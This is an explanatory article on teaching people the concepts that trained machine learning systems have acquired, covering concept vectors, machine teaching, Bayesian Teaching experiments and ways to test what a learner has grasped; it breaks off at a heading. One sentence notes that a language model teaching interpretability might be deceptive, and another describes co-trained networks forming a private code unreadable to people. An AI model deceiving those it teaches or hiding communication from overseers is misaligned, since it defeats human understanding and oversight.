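# Teaching people the concepts a machine has learned

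## What does it mean to teach a person a concept that a machine has learned?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program acquires its rules from data. Engineers supply examples and a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts the program until it scores well, without anyone writing down how to tell one case from another. Some of the resulting systems outplay every human at chess and Go, and they may do so partly by using ideas that no human has had. A small body of research examines whether people could learn those ideas. It draws on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained systems, and on the psychology of learning by example. Researchers hope that after a lesson, a person will judge cases the lesson didn't include the way the machine does.

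Suppose a fruit packer trains a program on thousands of photographs of peaches, each labelled with whether the peach was still sound two weeks later. The program becomes better than the packer's most experienced sorters at picking out peaches that will keep. Its makers cannot say which features it uses. It might be a shade of colour, the skin near the stem, or some combination nobody has a word for. A new sorter now has to learn to sort by eye the way the program does.

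The program can sort unfamiliar peaches because it has learned a *concept*, which is a reusable unit of knowledge that helps its holder sort cases or choose actions, including in cases not seen before. The phrase "unit of knowledge" comes from *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), which draws two requirements from it. A concept must be useful, as the concept of a beak is to someone looking for beaks on birds. It must also be minimal, meaning that it leaves out irrelevant detail. A list of ten thousand peaches with an accurate verdict on each would therefore not be a concept.

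The *target* is what the engineers want the lesson to convey. The sorter never sees it directly. She sees some photographs, or hears a remark about stems, and forms her own idea, called her *inferred model*, which she applies to the next crate. The engineers have to guess what she will infer from the lesson, and their assumption about this is the *learner model*. For example, if they show her three peaches that kept, all of them large and reddish, they have to guess whether she will conclude something about size or about colour. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, say that every method of explaining an AI system contains a learner model, whether or not its designers have spelled it out, and that an inaccurate one produces unreliable and confusing explanations.

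### Learning about the world and learning about the machine

The sorter's task is still ambiguous. She might be trying to learn which peaches will keep or which peaches the program will pass. These goals differ because the program sometimes makes mistakes.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, express the difference in symbols. Let f be the function that gives the true answer for each case x, and g the function that gives the machine's answer. The machine's error is a function z, where z(x) is 1 if f(x) and g(x) differ and 0 if they agree. A person has approximations of all three, written fᴴ, gᴴ and zᴴ, and the closer each is to the original, the better the person understands that function. In the packing shed, fᴴ is the sorter's idea of which peaches keep, and gᴴ is her idea of what the program does. Which functions a person needs to understand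 depends on the job. A doctor mostly needs to understand f, while an auditor checking whether a system breaks the law needs to understand g and z.

When people's own labels define the right answer, as in recognising objects in photographs, people already know f and the machine imitates their judgement. Chen and colleagues call this *emulation*. In a *discovery* task, such as guessing which hotel reviews are fake or sorting peaches by how long they will keep, people are unsure of f themselves. People can learn something new about the world from a machine's lesson only in discovery tasks, but they can learn about the machine in both kinds.

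A person can learn f perfectly and still fail to learn g. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict how an image-recognition network would label photographs, choosing between two labels each time. The network labelled one photograph of a barn with a weathervane "flagpole". Anyone who recognises the barn will label the picture correctly but mispredict the network's label. The researchers also calculated the score of a hypothetical participant who knows every true label and assumes that the network does too. That participant would predict all of the network's correct answers and none of its errors. Because the test contained two errors for every correct answer, the participant would agree with the network 33% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

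Real participants showed the same tendency. The 76 who received no explanation predicted the network's answer 85% of the time when it was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong, or about 50% overall. Another 66 saw helpful example images, together with maps of the regions that had mattered to the network. They predicted its answer more often when it was wrong (44%) but less often when it was right (79%), or 55% overall. The overall gain depends on the unusual mix of cases. If the same rates held for a network that is right nine times in ten, the group with explanations would do worse overall, at about 75% against 80%. It would still be better at predicting the network's errors, which is what an overseer cares about.

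The opposite failure is also possible. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic with a machine's help. An explanation that highlights the word "basketball" can teach the alien that the machine files such texts under sport. But the alien sees the word only as a string of bits, so the explanation doesn't teach it what sport is or when the machine has misclassified a text. They prove more generally that if an explanation comes from g alone, and the person already sees the machine's answer to the case, the explanation cannot further improve the person's grasp of f or z unless the person already knows something about the subject. This is because such an explanation contains no information about the truth beyond what went into the machine's answer.

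The theorem covers only what an explanation adds to an answer the person can already see. Someone who masters g for a very accurate machine may still learn most of f by doing so. The theorem does show how much depends on what the learner already knows. For example, one program for detecting fake hotel reviews gave weight to the word "Chicago". One reader may think the word irrelevant and distrust the verdict. Another may learn something about fake reviews by working out that the fakes in that collection were all about Chicago hotels, and that people who invent a stay tend to name the city because they cannot name the street.

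### How a network holds a concept

Most of these systems are neural networks. A network turns a photograph into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. The numbers a layer computes are the network's *activations* for that photograph at that layer. We can treat them as coordinates, which makes each photograph a point in a space with many dimensions.

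A concept may then correspond to a direction in that space. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes how to find one. To find "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, records the network's activations for both, and fits a flat boundary between the two groups of points. The direction at right angles to that boundary is the *concept vector*. On this reading, the further a new photograph's activations lie along the vector, the more strongly the network registers stripes. For the peaches, there might be a direction along which the keepers lie further out than the rest.

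This method needs an analyst who already has the concept and can collect examples of it, so finding a concept that no person has requires a different method. It also assumes that networks store concepts as straight directions. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption. They cite considerable experimental support for it, but accept that they may miss concepts stored in other ways.

A person can have the vector without having the concept. The sorter could memorise every number in it and be no better at sorting peaches. Reading the network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how each layer computes the next, would not help her either. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out that the computation itself is already an exact account of a network's behaviour, and that nobody regards having it as understanding the network.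 Similarly, biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without coming to understand the animal from the map. Some researchers do treat an exact reverse-engineering of the network as the ideal. Hewitt and colleagues reply that there is no obviously right level of detail at which to stop, whether circuits, single units or the silicon, and that the parts such an analysis picks out may be beyond what a person can take in. The worm example shows that a complete wiring map is not enough, but such a map could still be useful, and researchers find concept vectors themselves by looking inside the network.

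A description can also be too loose. It may be true that AlphaZero, a chess program, will give up material for a better position, but a player can't use that to decide what to do on move twenty. A teachable concept has to be less detailed than the program's weights but more specific than a general remark like this one.

### What people know and what machines know

Schut and colleagues draw human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, H and M, each including concepts and the abilities that go with them. ("Knowledge" here means information the system can use, and implies nothing about minds.) The overlap, M ∩ H, is what both have. H − M is what only people have, and M − H, or *machine-unique knowledge*, is what only machines have.

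The overlap between human and machine concepts can be surprisingly large. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read off its activations with good accuracy. The overlap need not hold throughout a network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different program that plays at grandmaster strength. They could recover concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65% from the deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. The lower accuracy shows that the human concept is harder to find in the deeper layers, but not whether anything a person could use has replaced it.

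The usual example of M − H is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game. Hewitt and colleagues suppose that some general pattern lay behind the move and say that people have yet to understand it. But a brilliant move does not by itself prove that the machine has learned a concept, because a machine may surpass people through sheer computing power, as a calculator does at long division. Schut and colleagues note this possibility and set it aside, because they are interested in new knowledge and in new ways of reasoning with old knowledge.

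The circles also have imprecise boundaries. What counts as H depends on whose knowledge one means, since a beginner lacks most of what a grandmaster has. Hewitt and colleagues expect the human and machine versions of even the concepts in the overlap to differ on close inspection. They cite the "sentiment neuron", a single activation in a language network that tracked fairly well whether a text was favourable or unfavourable. Researchers named it after a human concept, but they had found a machine concept that partly coincides with it. Hewitt and colleagues also argue that larger models should not be expected to close the gap by themselves, because the overlap grew while machines were catching up with people, and machines that go beyond people should be expected to widen the gap again.

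### What counts as having learned

A person sorting peaches will do better at once if a screen shows her the program's prediction for each peach, but she may just be copying the screen. According to Chen and colleagues, the most common way to measure human understanding is to see how well people decide with the machine's prediction in front of them. Better decisions under those conditions are welcome, but they are not evidence that she has learned the concept. Testing that requires turning the screen off and having her sort new peaches.

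A person's improvement might still come from practice rather than from the machine's explanation. The standard of *ultra-strong machine learning* accounts for this. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) defines a weak learner as a machine that gets better with data, and a strong learner as one that also expresses what it has learned in symbols people can read. An ultra-strong learner must produce explanations that measurably improve people's performance on new cases, compared with that of people who studied examples on their own.

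Being able to state a concept is a further achievement beyond being able to use it, and a person can have one ability without the other. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues in which people could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples, but could apply a definition that a program had learned to new cases. They were given the definition before they could use the concept. In chess, the skill may come first. Schut and colleagues taught four grandmasters using only example positions, and say the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying. A sorter who reliably picks the right peaches but can only say that they "look right" has learned the concept in the sense that matters to the packer, though she would have trouble teaching it to someone else.

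### Why anyone would want to

One motive is to extend human knowledge. Schut and colleagues propose that people should demand lessons from capable AI systems as well as labour, so that experts become more skilled and understand their field better. In science, people also have to take a discovery on the machine's authority if nobody can follow it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* suggests that the strongest test of an AI's explanation is whether the scientists it has taught can then solve problems or design experiments that were beyond them before. The aim here is to learn about the world, so a good lesson would leave out the machine's errors.

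For other researchers, who want to oversee AI systems, the errors are a large part of what people need to learn. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, describe translating a network's internal signals into meaningful concepts as a critical bottleneck. For example, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, and she cannot learn this from a list of the pixels that mattered. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models do the teaching in conversation, while keeping track of what the user has understood. Their aim is to keep people from falling further behind the systems they use. They concede that this suits high-stakes safety work less well, because the model might be deceptive and the method depends on its cooperation.

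Both aims reverse the usual direction of research on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed 411 papers published between January 2019 and January 2024 and concluded that the field often treats alignment as a one-way process of fitting AI to people. They call the other direction "aligning humans to AI", which covers helping people to understand and criticise AI systems as well as to adapt to them. Most of the studies of people working with AI assumed a machine less capable than its user, and such a machine would have little to teach its user.

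Work on concepts follows the same pattern. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that a machine must represent a situation as people do before it can share their values, and show formally that neglecting this leads to systematic mistakes about what people want. Even the phrase "machine teaching" usually means that a person teaches the machine. Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues (2025) built a tool for this kind of teaching, described in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories*. In their example, a user defines a sandwich as two slices of bread with meat in between, and the tool would ask about grilled cheese. The user then has to revise the definition, so the user does some of the learning too, but the concept is still one that people already had.

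## How can examples be chosen so that a person infers the machine's model?

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "machine teaching" more broadly, for any problem in which a teacher who already knows the target must choose examples that lead a particular learner to it. The teacher and the learner can each be a person or a program. In one example, a geologist wants to teach her students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. She knows the boundaries between the categories but cannot transfer that knowledge directly, so she has to decide which rocks to show. The engineers in the packing shed have a harder problem because they cannot state the program's rule. But they can run the program on any peach, and Zhu and colleagues point out that a teacher who knows how the target behaves may be able to pick good examples without a formula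 for it.

### The smallest sufficient lesson

Suppose a program accepts a whole number from 1 to 10 if it is at least t. The learner knows the rule has this form and thinks t is equally likely to be any of the ten numbers. The true value is 7. A teacher shows her some numbers and whether the program accepts each one. If she sees that it rejects 6 and accepts 7, she can infer that t is 7. If she sees instead that it rejects 2 and accepts 9, any value from 3 to 9 still fits, so the true value has a probability of only 1/7 even though both examples are correct.

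The *teaching dimension* of a rule is the size of the smallest set of examples that rules out every other candidate. For t = 7 it is two, since no single example is enough. For t = 1 it is one, because the program accepts the number 1 only when t = 1. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) defines the teaching dimension of a collection of rules as the largest teaching dimension of any rule in it, which is two for this collection. A rule that no set of examples can single out has an infinite teaching dimension.

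A teacher who knows the target can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Zhu and colleagues consider the same kind of rule, applied to all the numbers between 0 and 1, and ask how many examples it takes to locate the threshold to within 0.001. A learner who sees random examples needs about 1,000. A learner who can ask for the verdict on any number needs about 10, because each answer rules out half of the remaining interval. A teacher needs to show only two numbers, one just below the threshold and one just above it, and two would still be enough to locate the threshold a million times more precisely.

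Some simple rules take far more examples to teach. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) considers m items and m + 1 rules. Each item has a rule that accepts only that item, and the remaining rule accepts nothing. A teacher can teach any of the single-item rules by showing the one item it accepts. But to teach the rule that accepts nothing, the teacher has to show that all m items are rejected, because if any item is left out, the learner cannot exclude the rule that accepts only that item. To teach someone this way that none of the 500 peaches in a crate will keep, the teacher would have to show her all 500.

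These counts assume a learner who keeps every rule that fits the examples so far and has no preference among them. If she does prefer some rules to others, the counts can be very different. For example, a learner who assumes that the rule accepts nothing until she sees otherwise needs no examples to learn the rule that accepts nothing, and one example to learn any of the others. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* covers such learners with a *preference-based* teaching dimension, in which the target only has to be the learner's favourite among the rules that still fit the examples. A teacher has to know the learner's preferences to make use of them.

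A lesson can have costs besides the number of examples. In Zhu and colleagues' general formulation, the teacher chooses the lesson D that minimizes R(θ̂) + η·C(D). Here θ̂ is the model the learner infers from D, R measures how far that model falls short of the target, C is the cost of the lesson, and η is the weight given to that cost. When the learner is a person, C can include the mental effort each example demands. The teacher may also have to choose from a pool of real items, because an artificial image that would be ideal for teaching a program can look like nonsense to a person.

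### Choosing a lesson by what the learner will believe

Lessons for people seldom leave exactly one candidate standing. More often the learner ends up thinking some candidates likelier than others. *Bayesian Teaching*, the framework that Yang and colleagues propose for explaining AI systems, therefore scores a lesson by the probability it leads the learner to give the target. It has four components. The target is written Θ and the lesson x, which can be a set of examples. The learner model, P_L(Θ | x), is the probability that the learner will assign to Θ after seeing x. The teacher is a rule for choosing x:

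P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′)

P(x) is the prior on lessons, meaning how inclined the teacher is to use x before considering what it would teach. Dividing by the sum over every lesson x′ in the pool makes the probabilities add up to 1. The teacher picks a lesson with probability proportional to P_L(Θ | x) times P(x).

In the number example, a lesson can consist of one number that the program rejects and one that it accepts. The program rejects six numbers and accepts four, so the pool holds 24 lessons, and we can give them all the same prior. A lesson that shows a rejected number a and an accepted number b leaves b − a possible values of t, and the learner gives the true one a probability of 1/(b − a). This probability is 1 for the lesson with 6 and 7, and 1/7 for the lesson with 2 and 9. The teacher picks lessons in proportion to these probabilities, which sum to about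 6.26 over all 24 lessons. It therefore picks 6 and 7 about 16% of the time and 2 and 9 about 2% of the time, while a teacher choosing at random would pick each lesson about 4% of the time.

The teacher in the number example chooses the perfect lesson, 6 and 7, only 16% of the time. A designer can instead always use the lesson with the highest score, or take a middle course. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) describes an earlier model of teaching by Shafto and colleagues, which raises the learner's probability to a power α before comparing lessons. With α = 4, the teacher would choose 6 and 7 about 84% of the time.

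The designer can use the prior and the pool to build in other considerations. According to Yang and colleagues, researchers often use the prior to favour simpler explanations, and they might restrict the pool so that an explanation of a chest X-ray can highlight only the lungs. Restricting the pool can make the best lesson worse. If the number 6 were missing from the pool, the best remaining lesson would be 5 and 7, which would leave the learner undecided between t = 6 and t = 7.

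The best examples under this scheme may be quite atypical. Of the numbers the program accepts, 7 is the most marginal, which is why it is useful. Other methods look for prototypes, which show a concept as clearly as possible. Schut and colleagues used concept vectors to find prototypical positions in chess. Human teachers look for both kinds of example. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) cites evidence that adults and children prefer to teach with varied examples rather than similar ones, but it describes the way people trade variety against typicality as poorly understood.

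Learners may also take into account that somebody chose the examples to help them. Suppose the teacher can show only one accepted number, and shows 7. A learner who ignores how the example was chosen will consider every threshold from 1 to 7 equally likely, so she gives the true one a probability of 1/7, or 14%. Another learner might realise that a teacher with a lower threshold in mind would probably have shown a lower number. If she assumes that the teacher follows the Bayesian Teaching rule, she will give the true threshold a probability of about 29%, roughly twice as high.

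### When the learner model is wrong

The lesson with 6 and 7 works only if the learner knows that the rule is a threshold. If she doesn't, she may notice that 6 is even and 7 is odd, and conclude that the program accepts odd numbers. Suppose that before the lesson she gives "odd numbers" a probability of 1/2 and divides the other half equally among the ten thresholds. After the lesson she will give "odd numbers" a probability of about 91% and the true rule 9%. A better lesson for her would show that the program rejects 5 and accepts 7. She could then discard "odd numbers", because 5 is odd, and the probability of the true rule would rise to 1/2. A third example, showing that the program also rejects 6, would leave only the true rule.

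Teaching can go wrong even when the teacher's model of the learner is nearly right. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that fits a straight line through the origin but pulls its estimate of the slope towards zero, as many statistical programs do to avoid fitting a few data points too closely. To teach this learner a slope of 1, the teacher can show it a single point at x = 1, y = 2. The point lies above the true line, and the pull towards zero brings the estimate down to 1. But if the pull is twice as strong as the teacher assumed, the estimate will be 2/3. Zhu and colleagues add that giving people such false examples may raise ethical questions. They also suggest that a teacher who is unsure of the learner can ask it to make a prediction on a new item, then adjust the learner model accordingly. Teaching a whole class is still difficult, because in general no single set of examples is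 perfect for students who learn in different ways.

Milli and colleagues addressed a related problem when they trained a neural network to teach. If a teacher network and a student network train together, they can settle on a private code. The teacher might show a giraffe to mean "dog", which the student would learn to understand but a person would not. The researchers therefore trained the student first, on random examples of each concept, so that it learned to interpret examples in the ordinary way. Then they stopped changing the student and trained the teacher to pick examples for it. To teach "red", this teacher showed a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one, which have only their colour in common. In tasks of this type, 87% of its pairs shared only the required properties, compared with 36% of random pairs and none of the pairs from a teacher that had trained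 together with its student.

They then tried the teacher's examples on people. In one experiment, 60 participants had to learn ten concepts, each defined by two lengths. Lines close to either length belonged to the concept, and other lines did not. Half the participants saw two random examples of each concept, which came from the same length about half the time. The other half saw two examples from the teacher network, which had learned to show one line of each length. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each of five new lines was to belong to the concept. They got the concept right only if their ratings classified all five lines correctly. Participants with the network's examples got 18% of the concepts right, and those with random examples got 8%. Random ratings would get 3% to 4% right. The best participant with the network's examples got 70% right, while no one with random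 examples got more than 20%.

The chosen examples more than doubled the success rate but still failed more than four times out of five, partly because the scoring was strict. Milli and colleagues also suspect that many participants assumed each concept was a single range of lengths. Someone who assumes this and sees a short line and a long one will conclude that all the lines in between belong too. The network's examples mislead her in the same way that 6 and 7 mislead the learner who thinks of odd numbers. The researchers leave open how to make sure that a person is considering the right kind of concept. An obvious approach would be to tell people in advance that each concept has two lengths, but this experiment didn't test that.

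Another 80 people learned each concept, such as "red", from two pictures and then sorted four new ones. They got 76% right with the network's examples and 71% with random examples; guessing would give 50%. The researchers noticed that people tended to put too much weight on colour. A student network that had learned from random examples would not have this bias, so a teacher trained on it could not allow for the bias in people.

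### Predicting a machine that makes mistakes

People learning how a machine behaves start with an especially strong assumption that it judges as they do. Yang and colleagues call this *belief projection*. The two groups described earlier, one with explanations and one without, were part of a larger experiment on which parts of a lesson counteract it.

The researchers described the network to participants as a robot that had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. Each participant guessed which of two labels the robot had given to each of 150 photographs, and got no feedback. The researchers recruited 656 people online and analysed the answers of 631, leaving out those who had rushed. They assigned participants to 15 conditions, which differed in three ways. The labels were either real names or "Category A" and "Category B". Participants saw helpful example images, random ones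 or none. Some saw the maps of influential regions, called *saliency maps*, either in colour or with everything else blurred.

The researchers chose the examples using Bayesian Teaching. For each photograph, a program took sets of four images, two for each label, and calculated how likely the learner model was to give the network's answer after seeing only those four. Each photograph had about 100 billion possible sets, so the researchers had to search a sample of around a million. Sets that scored above 0.8 counted as helpful. The "random" sets had scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, so many of them pushed the learner model towards the wrong prediction.

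The effects depended on whether the network was right. The table gives the change in the odds that a participant would predict the network's answer, calculated from the coefficients Yang and colleagues report.

| Comparison | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps against no maps | Odds about 43% lower | Odds about 54% higher |
| Any examples against no examples | No significant difference | No significant difference |
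| Helpful examples against random ones | Odds about doubled | No significant difference |

Saliency maps made people more willing to believe that the network was wrong. If the map of the barn picture is brightest around the weathervane, a participant has some reason to suspect that the network answered "flagpole". But the maps had the same effect when the network was right, so people also predicted errors that had not happened. Helpful examples mostly confirmed correct answers, especially for unfamiliar categories, such as two similar breeds of terrier. They did better than random examples partly because some of the random sets were so bad. Across all conditions, people did no better with examples than without them.

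The pattern across categories also fits belief projection. Seven people rated how familiar they were with each pair of categories. The more familiar a pair was, the better participants predicted the network when it was right and the worse they predicted it when it was wrong. We should expect this if people predict their own answer and are surer of it for familiar categories. Saliency maps weakened the relationship with familiarity in both cases.

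The learner model predicted which examples would help people, but only when the network was right. When the network was wrong, the predictions had no detectable relation to what people did. Yang and colleagues infer that incorrect judgements are harder to teach. The design of the learner model may also have contributed. It was almost a copy of the network being explained, chosen because such networks label images much as people do, so it shared the network's mistakes. If it already tends to label a barn a flagpole, four example images can easily lead it to that answer, but a person who can see the barn needs much more evidence. To teach people about a machine's errors, a learner model would have to start from what people believe, including their belief that the machine agrees with them.

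People also assume that language models will choose as they would. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*) asked people to make economic decisions, such as ones about risk or generosity, and then to predict what the language model GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, with a bonus for accurate predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Each participant's predictions also followed their own choices.

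He and colleagues separate these two tendencies in a formula. If a is a person's own choice, m is the average person's choice and b is the machine's choice minus m, then she expects the machine to choose ρa + (1 − ρ)m + rb. Someone with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1. A larger ρ means that she projects more of herself onto the machine, and a smaller r means that she accounts for less of the difference between the machine and the average person. Suppose, for example, that the average person would give 40 dollars to a charity and the machine would give 70. With ρ = 1/2 and r = 1/3, someone who would give 20 herself expects the machine to give 40, and someone who would give 60 expects it to give 60. Both estimates are too low, and they differ because the two people would give different amounts themselves.

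He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of such systems predicted them better or projected their own choices onto them much less. People projected their choices onto other people about as much, though they predicted other people more accurately. The researchers accept that newer models may come closer to what people expect. But they think people will probably still tend to predict their own choice however good the model is, because people with different preferences would still make different predictions about the same answer.

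### The order of a lesson

In the number example, it makes no difference whether 6 or 7 comes first, but for people the order can matter. A common recommendation is to begin with easy cases, but the teacher then needs to know which cases beginners find easy. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) estimated this with a neural network trained to resist small, deliberately confusing changes to its input. Networks of this type tend to respond to images more as people do. The more strongly the network favoured an image's correct label, the more often people labelled the image correctly too. Adjusting the pixels to make the network favour the correct label more strongly could also make an image easier for people to recognise. In images of one moth species, for instance, the adjustment enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings.

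The lessons started with easy, enhanced images and moved towards harder, less altered ones. Beginners learned to tell apart species of moth, types of skin lesion, or benign and precancerous colon tissue. They then sorted new, unaltered images without feedback. Their accuracy above chance was 33% to 72% higher than that of people who had trained on random images, and they finished the same number of training trials in 20% to 23% less time. With four moth species, guessing gives 25% correct, so an improvement from 50% to 60% correct raises the margin above chance from 25 to 35 points, a gain of 40%.

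The result is encouraging for teaching with a network's help, but the participants were learning the true labels, not the network's answers. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the target was f, and the network served as a model of what learners find difficult. The 33% to 72% is also the combined effect of selection and enhancement.

The parts of a lesson can also build on one another. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with merge sort, which repeatedly merges short sorted sequences into longer ones. Participants had to arrange pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two at a time. Some learned to merge two sorted rows before they learned to sort, and others learned to sort first. Within each order, half the participants also saw explanations of merging, in words and pictures, which came from rules that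 a program had learned.

Ai and colleagues expected merging to be the better concept to learn first because it leaves fewer possible definitions of sorting to search. When their program can use merging as a building block, its definition of sorting has three clauses and draws on eight building blocks. Otherwise, the definition needs five clauses and draws on six. By their measure, having merging available shrinks the space of possible definitions from 6⁵ (7,776) to 8³ (512). They conjecture that people benefit similarly when they can reuse something they have already learned.

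Ai and colleagues recruited 124 people and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. Those who had learned merging first did significantly better at sorting. However, everyone took the sorting test last, so people who had learned merging first took it soon after practising sorting, whereas the others had worked on merging in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully rule out such order effects.

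The explanations made no significant difference to the scores for merging or sorting. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* reports a similar outcome from a more recent trial, in which people learned a strategy for choosing informative measurements, for example to find a single clog in a system of pipes by measuring the water pressure at different points. A program had learned the strategy, and a language model put it into words. In a preregistered analysis, these explanations did not improve people's choice of measurements or help them transfer the strategy to other problems.

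In the fruit experiment, the explanations may still have affected how people sorted. Ai and colleagues compared the order in which each participant weighed the fruits with the steps of known sorting methods. Among the 20 people who learned merging first and saw no explanations, the number who used something like merge sort at least once rose from 2 in training to 9 in the test. The program itself used merge sort, but the 20 who learned merging first with its explanations moved towards quick sort, which divides the items into those lighter and those heavier than a chosen one. The number who used quick sort rose from 7 to 13, and their answers were more accurate when they used it.

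## How can one tell that the person has learned the machine's concept and not another?

The people who turned to quick sort put the fruit in the right order without using the program's method. No one could have told the difference from the finished rows alone. The same problem arises with every concept, because a person's answers to a limited number of cases always fit more than one rule.

Suppose the program in the packing shed uses the skin near the stem to predict which peaches will keep, but the new sorter has concluded from her lesson that redder peaches keep better. In this orchard, peaches with the right kind of skin are usually also red, so her answers will match the program's on most peaches even though she has learned the wrong concept.

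### How much a score can show

Say the two rules give the same verdict on 95% of the peaches. A peach on which they differ is a *separating case*. The chance that 20 random peaches include no separating case is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a sorter who goes by colour would get a perfect score on more than a third of such tests. A tester would need 59 random peaches to have a 95% chance of including a separating case.

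A perfect score limits how often the sorter's rule is likely to depart from the program's, even though the tester usually doesn't know which wrong rule she might have. Suppose the sorter agrees with the program on 36 random peaches out of 36. If she would disagree with it on a fraction d of all peaches, the probability of this result is (1 − d)³⁶, which falls to 5% when d is about 8%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the sorter disagrees with the program on no more than about 8% of peaches. In a shed that handles 10,000 peaches a day, that still allows about 800 disagreements a day. Lowering the limit to 1% would require agreement on 299 random peaches in a row.

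Testing her on more cases never rules out every other concept. If she has sorted 20 of the 500 peaches in a crate, there are 2⁴⁸⁰ ways of sorting the rest, and each follows some rule that fits her answers so far. Nearly all of these rules are arbitrary lists that nobody would think of, so the tester needs to worry about the few that people find natural. For example, Muggleton and colleagues (2018) showed students a short program that defined "grandparent" under a meaningless name, and asked what it meant. Wrong answers included "grandfather". Someone who thinks it means "grandfather" will answer every question about the program correctly until one involves a grandmother.

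A tester who suspects a particular mistake can choose cases where the mistaken rule and the program's rule give different verdicts. Suppose the sorter follows her own rule nine times out of ten. If she gives the program's verdict on three peaches where the stem rule and the colour rule differ, that result is 9³, or 729, times as likely under the stem rule as under the colour rule. Three random peaches would probably include no such case. But chosen cases can only distinguish between rules the tester has thought of, so a test also needs random cases to reveal other mistaken rules. Random cases also give a better estimate of how often she will agree with the program in ordinary work.

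### Ruling out other reasons for a good score

The person may have known the concept before the lesson, so the tester needs a baseline. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) first tried to teach people noughts and crosses using a program's explanations. They found no consistent effect among London undergraduates, German middle-school pupils or online workers. Many of the adults already played well, which left little room for improvement. The researchers then disguised the game so that people would start out worse at it.

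The person may also improve just because she has practised or has seen the right answers to some examples. A comparison group that gets the same examples and time, but no explanation, shows how much of the gain comes from these. Testing whether one kind of lesson works better than another requires a group that receives the other kind. The 2025 trial in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* gave three groups examples with feedback. One group of 40 received nothing else, a second group of 62 also read explanations written by language models, and a third group of 42 also read short explanations written by experts.

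Testing the person on new cases ensures that she can't simply have memorised the verdicts on the old ones. If possible, the new cases should differ from the old ones in more than appearance. In the disguised game, the final test reused the positions from the first test, rotated and flipped. This made the two tests equally hard, but someone who recognised a position could have reused an earlier answer.

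Some agreement is due to chance. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked people to predict which of two classes an AI would choose for each of 20 graphs. Someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right, so in a group of 51 people, the size of one of the study's groups, we should expect about one to do so by luck. Chance agreement is higher when the person and the program both favor the same answer. If the peach program passes 80% of peaches, and a sorter passes 80% without looking at them, they will agree on about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A sorter who agrees with the program on 84% of peaches is halfway between 68% and 100%, so her kappa is 0.5.

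A person can also remember a rule during a test and forget it by the following week. Only a delayed retest can rule this out. Muggleton and colleagues' teaching experiment took about 20 minutes, and Ai, Muggleton and colleagues limited theirs to an hour, so neither could measure what people retained.

The last part of the test is to change the setting. The colour rule and the stem rule agree on 95% of the fruit in one orchard, but they may disagree more often in another, so the tester may not have to search for fruit that separates them. A new setting also shows whether the learner has tied the concept to superficial features of the examples. The 2025 trial taught people to locate faults in electrical circuits, then tested them on circuits, water pipes and searches through ordered lists, because good choices follow the same logic in all three.

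People can apply too much of what they learned in one setting to another, as well as too little. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) give the example of two programs that estimate the risk of heart disease and of diabetes. Body mass index affects both estimates at the same rate, but chest pain affects the heart disease estimate more. Someone who has learned how the first program works and assumes the second works the same way will be right about body mass index but wrong about chest pain. A transfer test therefore needs some cases where the machine's answer should change with the setting and some where it should stay the same.

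### Michie's scale

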